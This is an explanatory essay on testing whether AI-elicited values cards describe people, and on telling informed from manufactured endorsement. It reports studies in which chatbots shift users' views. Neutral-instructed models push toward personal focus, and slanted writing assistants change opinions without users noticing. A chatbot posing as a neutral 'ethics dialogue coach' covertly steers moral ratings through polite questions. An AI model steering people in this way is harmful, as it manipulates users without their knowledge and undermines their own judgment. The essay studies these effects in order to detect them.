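In 2024 they were preparing to train a model on a larger graph to find out whether people would prefer talking to it. That would test whether the graph is useful, but people could prefer the model even if the cards behind it misdescribe those who accepted them. A more direct test of the cards' accuracy is to compare the interviewer's conclusions with judgments that the person makes separately.

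### Predicting a person's judgments from a dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They wanted to build a personal reward model for each user. A reward model is software that scores an AI's behaviour so that developers can train the AI to behave better. Developers usually build a single reward model from many people's pooled ratings.

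In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo looked at examples of a blue figure collecting apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards with different owners. They said whether the figure behaved respectfully and why. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features they were using to decide and suggested others they might consider. Participants explained which of these mattered to them and could revise their answers. Finally, they judged the example the model was least certain about. A language model read the whole conversation and predicted how the person would judge new examples.

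The comparison system chose examples the same way and also collected explanations, but left out the reflective dialogue. A second study, with nine people, replaced the orchards with dilemmas in which a driverless car has to harm one group or another. Blair and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on people's judgments. The table shows how often each method predicted correctly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

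| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own judgments | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everybody's judgments | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27), though the second study had too few participants (nine) to estimate the size of the gain well. The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed and the system had few examples to learn from. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, and only two used the same set, so pooling their judgments was useless. They agreed more about the car, where the networks did much better than the dialogue.

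The dialogue needed only four examples in the first study and six in the second, but in the car study it took about 18 minutes on average, while people judged 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes. At that speed, 30 judgments would take about 7 minutes and give better predictions. For respect, the extra time improved accuracy somewhat, but the model was still wrong about a third of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better with or without the dialogue.

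Some of the 9-point gain may also come from the model changing people's views and then predicting the changed views. Participants judged the test examples after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Having people judge some of the examples before the dialogue as well would show how much of the gain came from this.

### Recognising one's own values

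*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) examines whether people recognise their own values in what a model infers from ordinary conversation. Twenty people, all in their twenties, messaged a chatbot called Day over several weeks. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants also filled in a standard 57-question questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition and personal security.

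In one test, participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as one about what wealthy people owe to society. They had written three of the questions themselves, as ones they would use to judge a possible friend. A model had written the four answers, basing one on the person's chats, one on their questionnaire, one on random values and one on the opposite of their apparent views. Participants rated each answer from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". The table shows the average ratings converted to a scale from 0% to 100%.

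| What the answer was based on | How much like me |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 35% |

The random answers are the most useful comparison. They use no information about the person but still score around the middle of the scale, partly because some participants found them pleasant and general enough to fit anybody. So only about 26 of the 77 points depend on what the model had learned from the chats. The gap with the opposite answers is larger, at 42 points, but people generally found those answers easy to spot. One participant, though, gave the top rating to both his own answer and its opposite, and explained that he saw no contradiction between them.

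The ratings also don't separate what an answer means from how it sounds. The version based on chats could copy people's phrases and mention details from their lives. One participant said a mention of national parks made the answer "feel personal". Details like this can help people recognise an answer without giving them much reason to endorse it.

Yun and colleagues also had a model fill in the questionnaire on each person's behalf. Participants then compared charts of their values in three rounds, without knowing where the charts came from. They saw the chart from their own answers beside its opposite, then the model's chart beside its opposite, and finally their own chart beside the model's. In the last round, 15 of the 20 preferred their own. Some of the other five had a good reason for choosing the model's chart, such as having misread questions in the questionnaire.

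On a six-point scale, the model's answers came within one point of the person's own 63.6% of the time. This figure overstates how well the model predicted individual answers, because always answering 4 would come within a point whenever the person chose 3, 4 or 5. For questions about forming one's own opinions, the model was within a point 74.6% of the time, but weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.01. A likely reason is that nearly all participants rated this value highly, so the model could come close without knowing anything about the individual.

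Participants could read the model's reasons after the last comparison, and some changed their minds about themselves. One had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and he then agreed that he didn't really think about it. But not mentioning something is weak evidence of not valuing it, since people don't discuss national security with every friend. The reasons also showed that other participants had misunderstood a question. Researchers should therefore record people's judgments both before and after showing them any explanation.

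### Checking a card against a wrong one

These studies suggest a way to find out whether Ruth's acceptance of her card means anything.

1. Before the interview, Ruth writes two or three sentences about what she pays attention to on such evenings. The researcher can later see which parts of the card were hers from the start.
2. After the interview, she sees the model's draft beside a plausible wrong card, unlabelled and in random order. For each card she answers "Does this describe what you pay attention to?" with yes, partly or no.
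3. She edits her own card. The software keeps the draft, the final version and a record of who suggested each change. If she still has an objection when the interview ends, her card counts as rejected.
4. A few days later, she judges both cards again and answers questions about new situations. Nobody tells her which card she accepted, since choice blindness means that she might defend whichever one she was shown as hers.

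The wrong card should come from another person's interview about the same case, and the same model should write it in the same style. An opposite card is too easy to reject, as nobody wants to be described as caring only about the next video. This invented card is harder:

**Keeping my word to myself**

Decide early how the evening will go, and stick to it.

- PLANS I made before I was tired
- EXCUSES that I would not accept from anybody else
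- PRIDE in stopping when I said I would
- HABITS that make tomorrow's plan easier to keep

Ruth could easily say yes to this too. Before the comparison, the researcher should also replace "my sister" on Ruth's card with "people I care about". Otherwise, Ruth can tell which card is hers without considering what either one says about her values.

The cards should recommend different things in the new situations. Suppose Ruth planned half an hour of videos after a miserable day, and the half hour is up while she is still laughing. Her own card recommends watching a little longer, while the stranger's card recommends stopping. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a similar check on a model that inferred people's views about privacy from a role-playing game. A few days after the game, the researchers asked participants ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside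 a café to get a discount, and compared their answers with the model's predictions. For Ruth, the researcher would make one set of predictions from each card. If the stranger's card predicts her answers just as well, her own card has not improved the predictions.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people each judge two cards, their own and a stranger's. If "partly" counts as a rejection, 88% accept their own card and 55% accept the stranger's.

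| | Accept the stranger's card | Reject the stranger's card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept their own card | 100 | 76 | 176 |
| Reject their own card | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

A report that gave only the 88% would suggest that the interviews had captured almost everybody's values. But more than half of these people would also have accepted a card from someone else's interview. The informative part is the difference, 88 − 55 = 33 points, because only this part depends on whose card it is. Since the same people judged both cards, the standard error comes from those who accepted one and rejected the other:

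√(76 + 10 − (76 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.04

or 4 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 25 to 41.

The share of people who sincerely accepted their card may be higher than 33%, because people share many values and some of the 100 who accepted both cards may really pay attention to everything on them. If all 200 cared about sleep and every card were about sleep, the gap would be zero even though every yes was sincere.

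The researcher can learn more about those 100 people by asking them about a situation in which their two cards recommend different things. If 80 of them choose what their own card recommends, the interviews picked up something about them that the yes-or-no question missed. If about 50 do, their own cards predict their choices no better than a stranger's would, and the researcher shouldn't use those cards to make decisions for them.

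## Telling informed endorsement from manufactured endorsement

Suppose Ruth accepts her own values card, rejects a stranger's, and tells the interviewer she is fine with wanting her evening videos. The card may describe her view accurately even if the interviewer talked her into that view half an hour earlier. A manufactured endorsement comes from the method or the interviewer rather than from the person's own reasons and information. Ruth may defend a manufactured endorsement as sincerely as an informed one, so her tone and reasons don't show which kind she has given.

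### Must an endorsement be free of steering?

On one view, help from an AI is legitimate as long as it adds true information and reasons that the person accepts. This view starts from the evidence that people construct many of their preferences as they answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the point well beyond surveys, arguing that people form wants by acting, using tools and watching others, and that asking people what they want already intervenes in what they want. If so, Ruth has no opinion free of influence for an interviewer to spoil. Her sleep diary and her friend's question about her sister both changed her mind, but hardly anyone would say that her view became less her own. Keeping language models away from her wouldn't free her from influence either, because she would go back to an app whose designers want her to keep watching.

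The opposing view is that an endorsement is Ruth's own only if nobody steered her to it. Suppose an interviewer wants her to approve of the videos. It tells her, truthfully, that they cheer her up and that she falls asleep no later after watching them, but it never mentions her sister. Ruth accepts each reason. If the interviewer had wanted the opposite answer, it would have talked about her sister and left out that the videos cheer her up, and she might have accepted those reasons just as readily. If so, her acceptance depends on which answer the interviewer wanted. She can't discover this by examining the reasons it gave her, because the problem is what it left out.

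Neither view works if taken literally. The first would let an interviewer pick whichever true facts lead to the answer it wants. The second would disqualify almost everything Ruth thinks, because parents, teachers and advertisers have been steering her since she was small. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and health services shape people's preferences on purpose, and most people want them to.

Supporters of the first view can repair it by requiring that Ruth also hear the important reasons on the other side. Supporters of the second can count influence as "steering" only if it would have led her to whichever answer the interviewer preferred. Either way, a researcher needs to know whether Ruth would have answered differently if the interviewer had leaned the other way. The researcher can't tell this from her one answer, but can estimate how often it happens by running an experiment with many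 people.

### Neutral models that moved people in one direction

An interviewer doesn't need a preferred answer to influence people. Rahman and colleagues tested this with models that had instructions to stay neutral. Each of their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit:

- whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the present one
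- whether an 18-year-old should become a personal trainer or study law, as his stepfather wants
- whether a young man who cares for his younger sibling should move two hours away.

After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and answered 19 of the 57 questions in a standard values questionnaire, a different 19 each time.

AI appeared only with the second dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions described them as a "thinking partner", named no values and forbade them to recommend anything. The remaining 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma on the same screen and couldn't reply to it.

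The main outcome was a score for personal focus:

score = (4*O* + 3*S*) / 7 − (5*C* + 5*T*) / 10

Here *O* is openness to change, *S* is personal success, *C* is tradition and security, and *T* is concern for others. Each is the person's average rating for those values minus their average rating for all 19 questions. The subtraction keeps someone who rates everything highly from seeming to care more about everything. The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are how many questions cover each group. A score above zero means the person puts personal interests ahead of social ones.

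To find the effect of chatting, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the chat group's, as in a deliberative poll:

effect = (chat group's later score − its first score) − (control group's later score − its first score)

In an invented example, the chat group moves from −0.40 to +0.10 while the control group moves from −0.35 to −0.25. The effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Comparing only the later scores would give 0.35, because it ignores the chat group's lower starting score.

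The table gives the actual effects, in points on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6.

| Model | Effect right after the chat | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

All three models moved people towards personal focus, mainly because they rated personal success as more important. Their ratings of concern for others fell by at most 0.2 points. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the effects were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none differed significantly from zero. About a third of this decline in the effects came from the control group's score continuing to rise, and the rest came from the chat groups' scores falling back.

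Participants' opinions of the models did not reliably predict who had shifted. They rated their model on seven measures, including quality, likeability and trust. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be due to chance. A study of 150 people might miss a weak link, but a researcher shouldn't rely on Ruth's opinion of an interviewer to tell whether it influenced her. The company that collects a thumbs-up has much the same problem.

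### Was it steering?

The experiment can't show whether the models informed people or steered them. The control text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the live models could raise new ones, so some of the shift may have come from good points that people hadn't thought of. People who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma. They may have shifted because they thought for longer, or because discussing a stranger's problem at length leads people to take the stranger's side.

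The control group read AI text too, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading but can't show how either compares with no AI. Participants advised strangers in a single session that typically lasted half an hour. They might have been harder or easier to influence on a question about their own lives. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

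The return to normal also doesn't mean that participants took back what they had written about the second dilemma. The last questionnaire came after a different dilemma, and nobody asked them whether they still stood by their earlier advice. Someone could go back to her usual priorities within ten minutes and still think, a year later, that she gave good advice about the job.

If Ruth approves her values card a minute after the interview, the card may partly record what the interview brought to mind. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation and again some time after it.

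They also found that people's advice shared more words with their own model's messages than with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that could produce this. People who write with an AI assistant partly stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and expand the ideas on the screen. Ruth might spend an interview considering the model's suggestions instead of remembering what her evenings are like. But the borrowed words didn't explain who shifted in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, so this remains a guess about the cause.

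### Assistants that take sides

Researchers have also built assistants that favour one answer on purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 arguing it is, another third received suggestions arguing it isn't, and the rest wrote without help. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

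Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. GPT-3 is long out of date, but there is little reason to think that people notice slant more easily in newer models.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people after the task what they had thought before it, because asking beforehand might have made them stick to their opinions. They found that the assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. So a researcher who forgets to ask Ruth for her view before the interview can't fully make up for it by asking her later what she used to think.

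*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, is a larger follow-up study with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling participants that the assistant might be biased, either before or after they wrote, did not significantly reduce the shift in their attitudes. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* points out that attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text. Rahman and colleagues add that live suggestions in this study moved people more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

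Warnings do seem to work when they give people a reason to be hostile towards the persuader. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a policy discussed it with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them while remaining truthful. ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured sources on the other side of politics.

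The warning may have protected people from manipulation, but here ChatGPT was defending the mainstream view of economists with arguments that were supposed to be true. Some respondents probably dismissed good arguments because they had come to see ChatGPT as a political opponent, so resisting an interviewer isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment.

### A persuader with the manners of a good interviewer

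The slanted writing assistants pushed everyone in a group the same way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the direction of the chatbot's push depended on each judgment a person made. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a father insisting that his son become a pilot. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

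The table shows average ratings for people who also answered two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own. Teng and colleagues therefore compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. The immediate effect remained for both upward and downward persuasion.

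The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the acts that people had first rated above 5, control ratings also fell over the two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. Teng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but a better test would compare the change from first rating to last in both conditions, and they don't report that comparison.

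They also conclude that people were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the other one. This evidence is rather indirect, because the other chatbot talked about pets and nobody asked participants whether they thought either chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

The chatbot's hidden instructions matter more for the dispute than the size of the effect does. They described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" whose main goal was to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective". It was to bring up motives, pressure and the chance to put things right with people who had judged an act harshly, and harm and duty with those who had judged it mildly. It did this through polite questions and never said which way it was pushing.

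The chatbot chose which way to push based on each person's first rating, whatever their reasons were. Raising considerations that people have neglected can be helpful, and good teachers do it, but they stop pushing when the student has a good answer. A reader of any single transcript could mistake the chatbot's behavior for good interviewing, and every consideration in the transcript might be true. To detect the pattern, a researcher would have to compare conversations with people who started on different sides.

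### Why persistence doesn't settle the matter

Keeping only the answers that people still give after a few weeks removes passing effects, such as the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured. But steering can last, as it did for some people after Strandberg and colleagues showed them false records of their political answers.

Changes that follow balanced briefings can also fade, as most of the policy shifts in Dallas did. A test based on persistence would sometimes favor the false records over the briefings, so the researcher has to find out why an answer lasted or faded.

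### Approval from the later standpoint

Another suggestion is to let the changed person decide. Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences as something that an AI system alters as it acts, much as it alters the rest of the world. They want changes in people's values to be "reflectively endorsed", among other conditions. The simplest way to make this exact is to ask whether the person approves of the change by the values she holds after it:

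V_later(new wants) > V_later(old wants)

Suppose an interviewer persuades Ruth that she should want to spend her evenings on unpaid overtime. V_later measures how good a life looks to Ruth by the values she holds later. The numbers are invented.

| | Life with her old wants | Life with the new wants |
|---|---|---|
| By her values before the interview | 6 | 3 |
| By her values after the interview | 4 | 9 |

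The change passes because 9 is greater than 4. But the interviewer produced the values in the second row, so any interviewer that is persuasive enough will pass, including one that manipulates people.

Requiring approval from both rows would block this change, since Ruth's earlier values favour the old wants by 6 to 3. It would also block many good changes. Someone who finds opera boring may see no point in becoming a person who spends her evenings on it, then take a course and be glad she did.

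For this reason, Kanwal and Tran's separate condition limiting manipulation looks necessary, but somebody still has to define manipulation. Ruth could help to do that before the interview begins. The researcher might ask which of these she would accept as a way of changing her mind: facts she can check, the best arguments on both sides, or true arguments picked to bring her to a particular answer. If she accepts the first two and rejects the third, she has set a standard that the interviewer had no chance to influence. She is judging the procedure and doesn't have to foresee where it will take her, so the rule leaves room for the opera course.

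### Interviewers with opposite emphasis

A researcher can then test how much people's answers depend on who interviews them. The procedure below combines the comparisons that the earlier experiments made separately.

1. Ask everyone whether they approve of wanting their evening videos as much as they do, before they see any AI text. To check whether this first answer makes people stubborn, skip it for a random half.
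2. Randomly assign people to no help, a fixed text that covers both sides, an interviewer that asks mostly about what the videos give them, or an interviewer that asks mostly about what the videos cost them. Then ask the question.
3. Ask again a month later, without any prompt.
4. Straight after that, show people who had an interviewer the considerations that the other interviewer raised, and ask again.
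5. Tell them how the interviewers worked and ask whether they still stand by their answer.

The two interviewers should run on the same model, ask the same number of questions and use the same sheet of checked facts. Neither may say anything false or recommend an answer. The researcher should tell participants beforehand that the interview may emphasise one side, because its influence on them could last.

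In an invented study with 200 people in each group, these are the percentages who endorse their want.

| Group | On the day | A month later | After the opposing case | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 55% | 54% | | |
| Balanced text | 57% | 56% | | |
| Interviewer stressing what the videos give | 70% | 66% | 58% | 57% |
| Interviewer stressing what the videos cost | 45% | 47% | 55% | 55% |

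On the day of the interview, the two interviewers' endorsement rates differ by 25 percentage points (95% interval about 16 to 34). Using real answers to the same question, a company that used only the first interviewer could report that 70% of its users endorse their viewing after a thoughtful conversation, while a campaign group that used only the second could report that most people don't.

The two percentages also limit how many people can have a view that doesn't depend on the interviewer. Suppose at first that nobody reacts against an interviewer by moving the other way. Then 45% would endorse the want under either interviewer, 30% under neither, and 25% only under the first. Of the people who endorsed it under the first interviewer, 36% (25 out of 70) would not have endorsed it under the second.

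The gap of 25 points means that at least 25% of people give an answer that depends on the interviewer. The share is larger if some people react against the interviewer. It could be as high as 85%, in which case 15% would endorse the want under both interviewers and nobody would reject it under both.

Despite the gap, some of those 25% may have given informed answers, because each interviewer gave people true considerations, and people who hear different facts may reasonably reach different conclusions. The later columns help to distinguish informed answers from manufactured ones.

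A month later, 19 points of the 25-point gap remain, so a researcher who relied on persistence would have accepted two incompatible results as settled. Once people hear the opposing case, the gap shrinks to 3 points. This suggests that many of the earlier answers depended on what the interviewer had left out, and that about 56% is a better estimate of informed endorsement. If the gap had stayed near 19 points, the first interviewer's influence would have lasted even after people heard the missing considerations, and manufactured endorsement would be the more likely explanation.

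The two groups might also have come together because people agree a little with whoever spoke last. The balanced text is some evidence against this, since people who read both sides at once also ended up at about 56%. Asking everyone again after another month would be a further check. If the two interviewed groups drift apart again, the opposing case had only a passing effect.

### What disclosure adds

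The last step could use this wording: "Your interviewer had instructions to ask mostly about what you gain from watching the videos. Other people had an interviewer that asked mostly about what they lose by watching. Do you still stand by your answer?"

If Ruth says yes, that is weaker evidence than it seems. In the successor study, people who learned of the slant kept most of their shifted attitudes, and few people in any of these studies could tell that an assistant had shifted their attitudes. Ruth may honestly believe she would have said the same to anybody. If she says no, she may be rejecting a view she no longer finds convincing, or she may just be annoyed at the researcher.

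People can also keep a result while objecting to how it came about. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. The AI versions made them seem more opinionated, among other things. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when they knew about them. They may have liked the better prose enough to accept a distorted version of their views. A researcher should therefore ask Ruth whether she stands by her answer and, separately, whether she minds how the interviewer got it, and let her rewrite the answer if she wants to.

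Even if disclosure is poor at detecting influence, it is still worth including because it affects how others may use the answer. If Ruth withdraws her approval after learning how the interviewer got it, nobody should keep citing it as hers.

### Slants that the test can't find

The test measures only influences that differ between the two interviewers. Suppose neither interviewer asks what Ruth owes to other people, because the model they both run on treats how she spends an evening as a matter of personal taste. Her sister then never comes up, the opposing case doesn't mention her either, and both groups come out at 56% when they might both have come out at 40%. Using models from different companies may not help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus, so interviewers built on them could produce closely matching results and still share the same slant.

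A shared slant might show up as a gap between the no-help group and both interviewed groups. If 55% endorse their want without help and 70% do so after either interview, the interviewers have something in common that moves people. That could equally be a slant or a useful fact that both mention, and the percentages can't distinguish the two. The researcher could add human interviewers with different opinions about phones, and ask critics of the model to read the transcripts and list what is missing. Comparing the transcripts with what people wrote beforehand about their evenings also helps. If forty people mentioned a relative and the interviewers followed this up with none of them, the researcher has found an omission. These checks would not reveal a consideration that everybody involved has overlooked.

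A small difference between the interviewers' results can also mean that both interviewers were too dull to influence participants. Before concluding that people's views are firm, the researcher should check that readers can tell from a transcript which emphasis the interviewer had, and that participants remember some of what the interviewer raised.

Some participants have been influenced by AI before the study starts. If Ruth has discussed her evenings with the same assistant every week for a year, it may already have shaped the answer she gives in the no-help group. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups, so the comparison between interviewers is still fair, but the 55% no longer measures what people think without AI. The researcher can ask about past use and report results separately for people who have never discussed the subject with an assistant, although those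 people probably differ from the others in other ways too.
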